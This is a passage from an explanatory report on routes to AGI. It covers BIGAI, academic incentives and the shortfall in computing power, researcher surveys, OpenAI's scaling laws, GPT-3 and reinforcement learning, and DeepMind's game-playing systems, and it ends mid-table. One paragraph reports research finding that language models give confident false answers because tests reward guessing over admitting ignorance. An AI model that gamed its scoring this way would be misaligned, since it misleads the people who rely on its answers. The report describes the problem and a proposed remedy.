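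BIGAI describes itself as a non-profit organisation affiliated with Peking University, Tsinghua University and other academic institutions. It is not a department of either university, but Zhu runs both BIGAI and Peking University's own AI institute, so the two institutes are closely linked. BIGAI's stated mission is to develop a unified theory of AI and use it to create general intelligent agents.

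In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020), including Song-Chun Zhu and MIT's Tenenbaum, set out a method called "small data, big tasks". They criticised deep learning for using massive amounts of data to train a classifier for one narrow task. A classifier for chairs, for instance, might need thousands of labelled photographs and would then recognise nothing else. A person who has never seen a tree stump can tell at once that it would make a seat, because it is flat on top, about the right height and strong enough to bear someone's weight. Zhu and colleagues wanted a single system with enough common sense about physics, causes and people's intentions to make judgements like that. It would use what it already understood to work out which features mattered for a new task, so it would need only a few examples.

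This was a fair criticism of most image classifiers in 2020. It fits language models less well because they perform many tasks, though they use enormous amounts of data to do so. The complaint that they need too much training text, which Joscha Bach also makes, still applies. Whether that matters depends on the goal. A company with plenty of text and computing power may not mind, but a robot that has to learn the habits of one household will have far less data to learn from.

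Zhu still defends his approach. Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, reports his argument that China should explore several routes at once, including small data and models of human cognition, rather than copy the American concentration on large language models. Later that year *AI gets a mind of its own*, an article sponsored by BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute, presented the cheaply trained model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a welcome development for Zhu. But that model is itself a large language model, so its success shows that the rival method can become cheaper.

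BIGAI easily passes the tests of stated goal and organisation. In a keynote abstract, *Big Task Small Data, 1001-AI*, Zhu proposes criteria for AGI, a cognitive architecture and a simulated environment in which agents deal with both objects and people. Yet the institute, too, divides its research into areas such as computer vision, with subfields including scene understanding and embodied vision. It differs from an American laboratory mainly in having one director and one declared theory to unite these areas. The method test remains open until an agent built this way handles a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

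### How a university agenda forms

Academics can end up working on something smaller than AGI even if they have nothing against it. For example, a professor might want to build an agent that keeps learning throughout its life, but have five doctoral students and no engineers. Each student needs a thesis that is recognisably their own and that one person can finish in about five years, so she would divide the project into five parts.

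A professor who wants to study lifelong learning in robots needs money, and the open grant call is for robots that help elderly people at home. She can't promise lifelong learning, because the funder's reviewers will want milestones, but she can promise a robot that learns where a household keeps its dishes. One student works on the robot's tendency to forget old objects when it learns new ones. The next conference deadline is eight months away, and the conference's reviewers will expect a comparison with earlier methods, so he uses a standard collection of photographs and leaves the robot for later. He shows that his method reduces forgetting by 12%, using a small neural network because the group owns only eight suitable processors.

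By then the student needs a job, and three more papers on forgetting would help him get it. Two years spent combining his work with that of the other four students might produce one paper or none. After five years the professor has several good theses but no agent, although nobody decided against pursuing general intelligence.

In the thread that Rodriguez-Labra started, OpenCog developer Linas Vepstas said that academics stay close to the mainstream because they have to write proposals that funders won't reject. Without grants, he said, they cannot pay students, buy equipment or win tenure. As a physics student, he had wanted to study chaos but heard that only cranks did so, shortly before chaos theory became famous. Vepstas felt that academia had ignored his own work, which may have biased his account, but the incentive he describes would exist regardless of his experience.

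Goertzel added that many AGI enthusiasts leave academia. Some spend years on narrow AI in industry to pay their bills and work on AGI on the side. In 2021, he thought venture capitalists had arguably put more money into AGI research than governments had, and gave DeepMind and OpenAI as examples.

Public funders sometimes support broader work, as they did at MIT, and American computing researchers have asked for it. The Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, produced after three workshops with AAAI's support, has a section on "integrated intelligence" that calls for major research efforts that begin with a science of how to integrate intelligent systems. A professor could build a general system under that heading without writing "AGI" in a proposal.

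A strong defence of the process is that work on bounded problems has sometimes mattered more than grand plans. In 2012 a group at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. It was the kind of classifier that Zhu and colleagues later criticised, and it won by such a wide margin that much of the field turned to large neural networks, including the ones behind today's language models. Most bounded projects have no such effect, and nobody at the time could have predicted from mission statements that this one would.

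### The gap in computing power

Universities could once test their most ambitious ideas on their own machines, but they mostly cannot do so for large general-purpose models. AAAI's panel writes that companies build the leading models because of the scale and cost involved, and that more and more researchers work in companies because the hardware is there. Stanford's 2025 AI Index attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023.

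California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A university department with 64 good processors, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would have a combined rate of about 2.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of that size would take about 124 years.

More funding is unlikely to close the gap between universities and companies. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, about 2.6 times the 2024 figure, and no science budget is growing nearly as fast. DeepSeek's model offers some hope, since its reported training cost of under $6 million is within the range of a large research grant, but that figure excludes the experiments before the final run, which a university would also have to pay for.

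The shortage limits which questions academics can investigate. They can study models that companies release, train small ones, or work on theory and measurement. They can't easily test whether an idea still works at the largest scale, which often decides whether a company will adopt it. If the scaling hypothesis is right, academic laboratories can't take the most direct route to AGI, even if their professors want to. If it is wrong, cheap experiments with unusual methods may be more valuable, and universities are well suited to them.

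*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 authors of AI papers, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. A majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. When asked for their greatest worry, very few named anything about the research system, though one wrote that the "leading edge of research is not in universities".

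### A weaker stigma

Vepstas called academia "actively hostile" to AGI in 2021, and Rodriguez-Labra said he could see the disbelief in the eyes of the professors he had approached. AAAI's panel traces such attitudes to the field's history. AI went through several "winters", when funders lost patience after researchers had promised too much, and other computer scientists often looked down on the field. Before deep learning took off, many machine learning researchers avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed that their work was rigorous statistics. They learned to leave speculation about the future to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom.

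Much of this has changed. The panel notes that many leading academics broke the old norm when they signed open letters such as the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments. Its report also has a chapter on AGI, with contributions from Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Peter Norvig of Google. AGI was also the first subject in a series of video discussions by panel members (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025).

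The best numbers come from a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in the summer of 2024, in which 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so people may have agreed to different things, but researchers are no longer dismissed as cranks for a belief that half the profession holds. Some suspicion persists among respondents who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% of whom named hype as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 2% of those who did.

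The objections have also changed. Researchers used to tell students that AGI was impossible or absurdly distant. Now some argue that it is the wrong goal, as in the position paper *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, and others that companies are approaching it too fast. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A department might now hesitate to open an AGI laboratory because it takes the possibility of AGI seriously.

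### What researchers think of scaling

The most widely quoted figure on academic opinion comes from AAAI's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

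Considerably fewer people may have answered the questions on AGI. Respondents could choose their topics, and only about 55% (roughly 260 people) answered on reasoning and 31% (roughly 150) on embodied AI. AAAI's panel warns about self-selection in the smaller group.

Press reports went further than the answers. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presented the result as evidence that the field was going about AGI the wrong way. But someone could think that scaling will supply most of what AGI needs and still call it unlikely to succeed on its own. The scaling hypothesis allows for modest additions, so even a person who accepts it could have sided with the 76%, depending on how much they think an approach can change and still be "current".

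Some of the doubters have a deeper objection. TechSpot reports that Russell, who served on the panel, told New Scientist that the vast investment in scaling had always seemed misplaced without a comparable effort to understand what was going on. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, holds in IBM's *Beyond big models* that models must truly understand and not merely predict. In the reasoning part of the survey, 62% of respondents estimated that symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning.

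The survey also asked about priorities. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents gave priority to "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% to "the direct pursuit of AGI". A laboratory could do both by pursuing AGI directly and refusing to release anything too risky, so the answers are better evidence of caution than of disbelief in AGI. And 23% is a large minority for a goal on which, by some accounts, only a tiny number of people work. Given the incentives in the professor's story, one would expect roughly this gap between what these researchers would prioritise and what universities are organised to do.

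### Opinion as a guide to the future

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reports forecasts of when AGI will arrive from a panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers who answered in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. An expert who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

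This is compatible with AAAI's result, because one survey was about whether scaling would work and the other was about when any method would. A researcher could doubt scaling and still expect AGI in 2045.

Neither answer tells us much about what will happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, because it has never arrived, and that their forecasts are unstable. In 2022 the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the median was 2047. The answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who is asked. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined to take part in one of these surveys because he objected to how it framed the risk of extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates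 Apocalyptic Risks*. People who share his view may be missing from the results.

Short-range forecasts are easier to check, and they have mostly been too cautious. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

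Academics may be more prone to this error than people in companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier labs. Lab staff have better information because they see unreleased models, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on fast progress. Todd's results suggest that the lab staff were closer to right about recent progress. They do not show that the 76% were wrong about scaling, because a method can improve faster than expected and still stop short of general intelligence.

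## OpenAI and the case for scaling

Since publishing its charter in 2018, OpenAI has promised to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". It also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI. If a careful project came close first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

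The goal has outlasted some of these promises. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), a blog post, reports that chief executive Sam Altman published new principles in April 2026 that mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the charter, and omit the pledge to stop competing. The charter, including the pledge, was still on OpenAI's website in June. Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company, but the statement still names AGI. OpenAI therefore easily passes the test of stated goals, although its methods have changed much more than its goal.

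### From separate projects to one model

In 2016 OpenAI planned to build a household robot, a single agent that could play many games, and an agent that could carry out instructions in ordinary language. It saw no promising algorithms for holding a conversation or fully understanding a document.

OpenAI's best-known early system, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. It learned by playing against itself for ten months and beat the world champions in 2019. It was a narrow system, since it could play nothing else and knew only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. But the project also tested large-scale reinforcement learning as a method. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with setting the project's research direction and building the first version of its training software, which showed early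 benefits of large-scale computing in reinforcement learning. Pachocki is now OpenAI's chief scientist.

Another team taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The hand's neural network was trained in simulations that kept varying friction, weights and sizes, so that it would also work with a real cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the network controlled the fingers. On the hardest scrambles, the hand succeeded in about 20% of attempts.

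OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020, a few months after it unveiled its language model GPT-3. *Bye Bye Bots* reports that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba blamed a lack of data. VentureBeat quotes him as saying on a podcast that pretraining gives models "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'". The number is a figure of speech, but the reasoning behind it is that people had already written an enormous amount of text, whereas a robotics team has to generate its own data. VentureBeat suggests that OpenAI also had commercial reasons to close the team, which is compatible with Zaremba's explanation.

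OpenAI returned to robotics with general-purpose models. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) describes job advertisements for engineers to train large language models that also handle images and other data, for use in partners' robots.

OpenAI made a similar choice about video in 2026. In an April interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), Brockman calls the company's Sora video models a "different branch of the tech tree" from its GPT models. He says OpenAI lacks the computing power to pursue both for products, so Sora research will continue only for robotics. OpenAI is keeping image generation because it uses the GPT architecture. Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on one branch, Brockman replies "absolutely, yes", but argues that a company has to choose.

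OpenAI now looks more like a single AGI project than it did in 2018, when its teams were building systems that had little in common. This concentration would also suit a business that wanted to sell one product for office work, and Brockman gives both reasons for it. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, a summary of another interview, mentions a three-step technical plan, made at a founding retreat, that OpenAI has followed for a decade. If so, OpenAI is closer to having the kind of plan that Voss and Jovanović demand than its critics suppose. However, the plan left a great deal to be decided later, since it allowed for a robot hand, a Dota player and a video generator.

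### What a scaling law predicts

OpenAI could justify larger training runs partly because it could predict some of their results. Its researchers, led by Jared Kaplan, published scaling laws for language models in 2020. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average of the error −log *p* over a large body of text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training data, because even a perfect predictor cannot always predict which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little text.

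Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and recorded the final loss of each. They then fitted the formula's five constants to those losses, using a measure that limits the influence of unusual runs. They obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The first row below applies the formula to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team trained to test their results. Each later row has ten times as many parameters and tokens as the row above it.

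| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so each row costs a hundred times as much as the one above it.

The formula also helps a developer divide a fixed budget between size and data. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or fewer than two per parameter, so it was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mistake to the 2020 laws, which relied on early stages of training and so favoured large models trained for too few steps. Chinchilla used about the same computing power as Gopher, DeepMind's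 earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and outperformed it on most tests.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters changes slowly as computing budgets grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that it is proportional to computing power raised to (a − b)/(a + b). With the published constants, this exponent is about 0.1, so a budget a hundred times larger calls for only about 1.6 times as many tokens per parameter.

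The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. For Gopher's computing budget, Hoffmann's formula gives an ideal size of 40 billion parameters, but the team chose 70 billion after also using two other methods. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, used a different collection of text, assumed that a and b were equal, and arrived at 70 billion. Extrapolation is a bigger problem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the formula to predict the loss of large training runs from small ones, and found that the predictions got worse as the difference in computing power grew.

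#### Diminishing returns and limited text

Critics of scaling often point to diminishing returns, which the formula also predicts. Each hundredfold increase in compute only halves the avoidable error (the part of the loss above E), which falls from about 0.25 to 0.12 and then to 0.06.

Supporters reply that usefulness does not improve in proportion to the loss. Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps and cannot recover from a mistake. At 99% reliability per step it finishes about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes about 90% of the time. A small improvement in reliability could therefore turn a tool that needs constant supervision into one that usually completes the job. Large practical gains are possible even with diminishing returns in the loss, but they are not guaranteed, because the formula does not relate loss to reliability.

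A shortage of text is a separate problem. The training run in the last row of the table needs 140 trillion tokens, while Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people was about 300 trillion. One more tenfold step would require more than that. Developers can reuse text up to a point. Muennighoff's team found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using new text, but that further repetition eventually stopped helping.

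In April 2026 Brockman described another way around the shortage, which is to build environments where models can practise. For example, OpenAI created training data from realistic software projects, with their untidy code and interruptions. Models can keep practising after the supply of new text runs out, but somebody has to design the environments and the checks. Zaremba had found this kind of self-generated experience very expensive for robots, but it has become more attractive because a pretrained model already has enough knowledge to learn from its attempts.

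### GPT-3 and the tasks nobody trained it for

The formula predicts a model's average error on text, but not which abilities the model will have. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, on a geometric average, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16%. Those two numbers don't show whether the larger model can plan a journey or find a fault in a contract.

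OpenAI's GPT-3 experiment was the first strong evidence that a lower loss brings wider abilities. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues trained eight models of similar design, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They trained every model on 300 billion tokens, so that differences between them would come mainly from size.

The team then described tasks to the models in text, with no examples, one example, or as many as would fit in the prompt, usually between 10 and 100. A translation test might start with several English words and their French equivalents and end with an English word on its own. The model had to continue the pattern. Its parameters did not change, so any learning came from the prompt.

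Average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with size in all three conditions, and rose fastest when the models had several examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that on some tasks GPT-3 beat the best models trained specifically for them with far more examples. It did not beat such models on other tasks, including SuperGLUE and SQuAD2, two well-known sets of questions about language and reading. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and showed little of this ability.

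The most striking results were in arithmetic. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit additions. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, managed two-digit sums only about half the time and rarely solved anything harder. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown's team searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17.

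The 2022 formula predicts losses of about 2.09 for the smaller of these two models and 2.00 for GPT-3. These figures are approximate because the formula was fitted to models trained on different text, but such a small difference would not have led anyone to expect so large an improvement at adding numbers.

Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing marking can make steady progress look like a jump. If a model gets each digit right 70% of the time, it will get a three-digit answer completely right about 34% of the time, compared with 86% if it gets each digit right 95% of the time. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked much smoother. Their work makes abilities seem more predictable in principle, but a developer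 would still need to know which skill to measure, and the loss formula does not identify it.

GPT-3 did tasks it had not been specifically trained for, but its training text contained translations, sums and quizzes. The experiment showed that one training procedure can produce many skills at once, which OpenAI's Dota player had not shown. It could not show how well the model would handle a problem unlike anything people had written about. Later studies of transfer address that question more directly.

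Researchers who met to discuss GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities came from scaling alone, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). One of them compared such models to particle accelerators because both need large teams with different kinds of expertise. This matters for the organisation test because an engineer at OpenAI with the narrow job of maintaining computer clusters can still be part of a project to build a general system.

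### The scaling hypothesis

Rich Sutton had given the historical argument for scaling a year before GPT-3, in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first and satisfied the researchers. Simpler methods that could use more computing power later overtook these programs. Sutton concluded that AI researchers should rely on search and learning, general methods that keep improving as computers get cheaper, and should stop trying to write the contents of minds into their programs.

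Sutton's essay is a powerful argument against projects such as Cyc, which relies on hand-written facts. It gives less support to language models than many of their admirers assume. Sutton argues that some general method will win, but he doubts that language models are enough. He has objected that they learn by imitating what people wrote, whereas an intelligent agent should learn from the consequences of its own actions.

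The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in his 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis" that once developers have an architecture that can keep growing, they can train larger and larger neural networks on larger and more varied datasets, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to keep reducing the error. A model first learns which words are common, then some grammar, and these account for most of the early improvement. The remaining errors are harder to remove because avoiding many of them requires skills such as arithmetic.

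This supplies the link between loss and ability that the formula lacks, but it rests on an assumption about what a model learns next. A network can also lower its average error by memorising the names of minor footballers or the standard wording of leases. The loss weights every token equally, so a wrong step that ruins a proof may add no more to it than an unexpected synonym. GPT-3's arithmetic suggests that models do learn general procedures, at least for common problems. The hypothesis also says they will learn them for most of what people can do, which no scaling law can establish.

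Branwen's argument also explains why the two sides describe the same work so differently. If general reasoning is the most efficient way to reduce error, then enlarging a text predictor is direct work on general intelligence, even if nobody on the team has a theory of how minds work. But enlarging it produces a broader collection of narrow skills if memorising details is more efficient for most of the remaining error.

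### Scaling after pretraining

In addition to pretraining, OpenAI now scales reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and the computing power a model uses while answering. Its o1 model, released in September 2024, wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. On a difficult American school mathematics competition, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers.

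In January 2025, DeepSeek provided a cleaner comparison by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing it human examples of reasoning. Accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model stayed the same size, so the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from using more computing power to answer each question.

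Scaling reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to measure how results improve with training. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. A company that just trained for longer would eventually gain very little, so it also has to find better methods and new tasks.

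Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after this training, giving them many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. By this measure, the original models often matched or beat the trained ones, which suggests that training had made them more reliable at solving problems they could already sometimes solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training on more varied tasks had produced solutions that the original model could not find in any number of attempts. Whether models gain new abilities seems to depend largely on how long and how broadly a developer trains them, which offers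 some support for the scaling hypothesis.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest evidence from 2026 that OpenAI still believes in larger training runs. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the model came from the company's largest run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised processors in Texas. Astra helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers and set new records on several scientific tests. For the first time, OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising the training. Because the supervision changed along with the size of the run, an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement came from size.

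Brockman argues that the stages multiply each other's benefits. A better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes at the start of reinforcement learning, so it learns faster. But reinforcement learning requires a huge number of attempts, and each attempt takes more compute if the model is larger. Developers therefore often train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute but does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

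Altman also admitted in an interview with TIME that OpenAI was not where it had wanted to be in its product direction or its pretraining research, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). His admission suggests that pretraining still depends on research as well as money.

The same summary describes a demonstration in which 16 Astra agents worked together on a research-level mathematics problem. Running several agents together is another way to use more computing power when the model is used. It also depends on the software around the model, which Brockman calls the harness. The harness controls the model's tools, its memory and the information it receives. Brockman says progress is "no longer just about the model". In support of this, Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning.

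#### Errors that scale has not removed

In April 2026, Brockman still described OpenAI's models as "jagged": far better than people at many tasks, such as writing code, but poor at some very basic ones. This was partly because OpenAI had become good at training models on tasks with measurable results, and a poem is much harder to grade than a sum or a program. OpenAI now uses models to grade more open-ended work against written criteria, which extends the method to new areas but makes the results depend on how well those models grade.

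Language models make confident false statements for a related reason. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues pointed out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of guessing somebody's birthday correctly will therefore score better if it always guesses. A larger model may know more birthdays, but it still has an incentive to guess the rest. Kalai's team proposed penalising confident errors.

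Supporters of scaling can fairly reply that errors like these come from the way developers reward models, and are little evidence of the limits of large networks. But this implies that size alone does not fix the errors, and that someone has to notice what is wrong and design a better reward.

#### New ideas or more computing power?

Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size using about the same computing power for training, because its developers had found a better way to divide that power between model size and training data. Reinforcement learning later produced large gains from the same pretrained model. Sceptics can therefore argue that much of the progress came from new ideas rather than scale.

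*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) is the best attempt to separate the effects of better methods from those of greater computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues examined models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Developers increased their computing power even faster over the same period, and Ho's team attributed most of the total improvement to that increase. Their analysis covers pretraining and ends before the reasoning models, so it may understate the importance of newer ideas.

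Ideas and scale are also hard to separate in practice, because many ideas are valuable for letting developers use more computing power well. The best example is the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. It could process all the words of a training passage in parallel, whereas earlier language networks had to take them one at a time. Sutton's lesson is compatible with this kind of invention, since he was arguing for ideas that keep working at larger scale.

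Supporters and critics of the scaling hypothesis disagree mainly about how large the missing ideas are. Supporters can count reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better harnesses as modest additions. But if they count every future discovery this way, nothing could disprove the hypothesis. A fair test would require them to say in advance what would count against it, such as a need to replace pretraining or to let the network's parameters change during use.

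### How near OpenAI's leaders think AGI is

In a Forbes profile early in 2026, Altman said "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days later he called this a "spiritual" statement and said AGI would still need many "medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces both remarks. The correction puts Altman near the edge of the scaling hypothesis, because many medium-sized breakthroughs are more than most people would call a modest addition to scaling.

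Brockman sounded more confident about the method in April. He told Kantrowitz that the debate over how far text models can go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". He put OpenAI "70-80% there" and expected to reach AGI within a couple of years. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, dispute that language models alone will be enough. In July Altman went further, saying on a podcast quoted by Fortune, "We are now, like, in the singularity". The term usually refers to a period when AI improves so quickly that people can no longer predict what follows.

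By September Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and he ended the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Reporters disagreed about the company's own position. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, wrote that the company was not officially calling it AGI. Fried's account fits Horne's better, because in it Brockman gives a personal opinion and leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

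Brockman's standard is also easier to meet than the charter's. In April he described AGI as a system that could do almost any intellectual task a person does with a computer, but with uneven abilities. The charter requires systems to be highly autonomous and to outperform people at most economically valuable work, much of which is done away from computers. Astra could meet his standard and still fall well short of the charter's. OpenAI still has important intellectual work left to automate. The Chinese summary of Heath's article reports that Astra could do work that would take a junior AI researcher a week, while Altman's target for a true automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

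## Google DeepMind, which builds both specialised and general systems

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), Hassabis already believed that AGI was achievable when machines could not yet reliably tell a cat from a dog. Google bought the company in 2014. Yet DeepMind became famous for systems that each did one thing. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) lists two of them first in its biographical note: AlphaGo, which in 2016 became the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein structures.

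DeepMind said it worked on games because they were a cheap place to develop learning methods that would later work outside games. The programs that followed AlphaGo are a good test of that explanation, because each needed less human help than the one before.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. David Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaGo, which used neural networks to narrow the search. They trained one network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server, and improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They trained another to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo looked ahead mainly along moves that a good player might consider and evaluated the positions it reached. The team supplied the rules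 and some expert descriptions of the board, such as whether a stone could escape a common type of capture.

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games or expert descriptions. It started with random moves, played itself for three days, and then won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Later that year, AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

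In each position, AlphaZero's network gives every legal move a probability *p* and estimates the result as *v*, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. During training, a search then explores 800 continuations, favouring moves that look promising or that it has hardly tried. Suppose the network gave one move a probability of 30%, but the search spent 480 of its 800 continuations on it. The target for that move becomes 60%. When the game ends with result *z*, the training program adjusts the network to reduce this error:

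(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here π is the share of the search that went to each move, and the sum covers all legal moves. If the network had estimated 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term would be 0.64. The second term closely resembles the error that developers minimise when pretraining a language model, except that the target comes from the program's own search instead of human-written text. Searching ahead usually gives a better judgement of the moves than the network's initial estimate, so the network has a better target to imitate.

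AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games and lost six.

AlphaZero still needed the rules to look ahead. In 2019, MuZero learned a substitute for them. One part of its network turned the current board or screen into a set of numbers, and another predicted how each possible action would change those numbers and what reward would follow. The numbers had to help predict rewards, good moves and the final result, but did not have to describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games.

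| System | Human help it no longer needed | What people still supplied |
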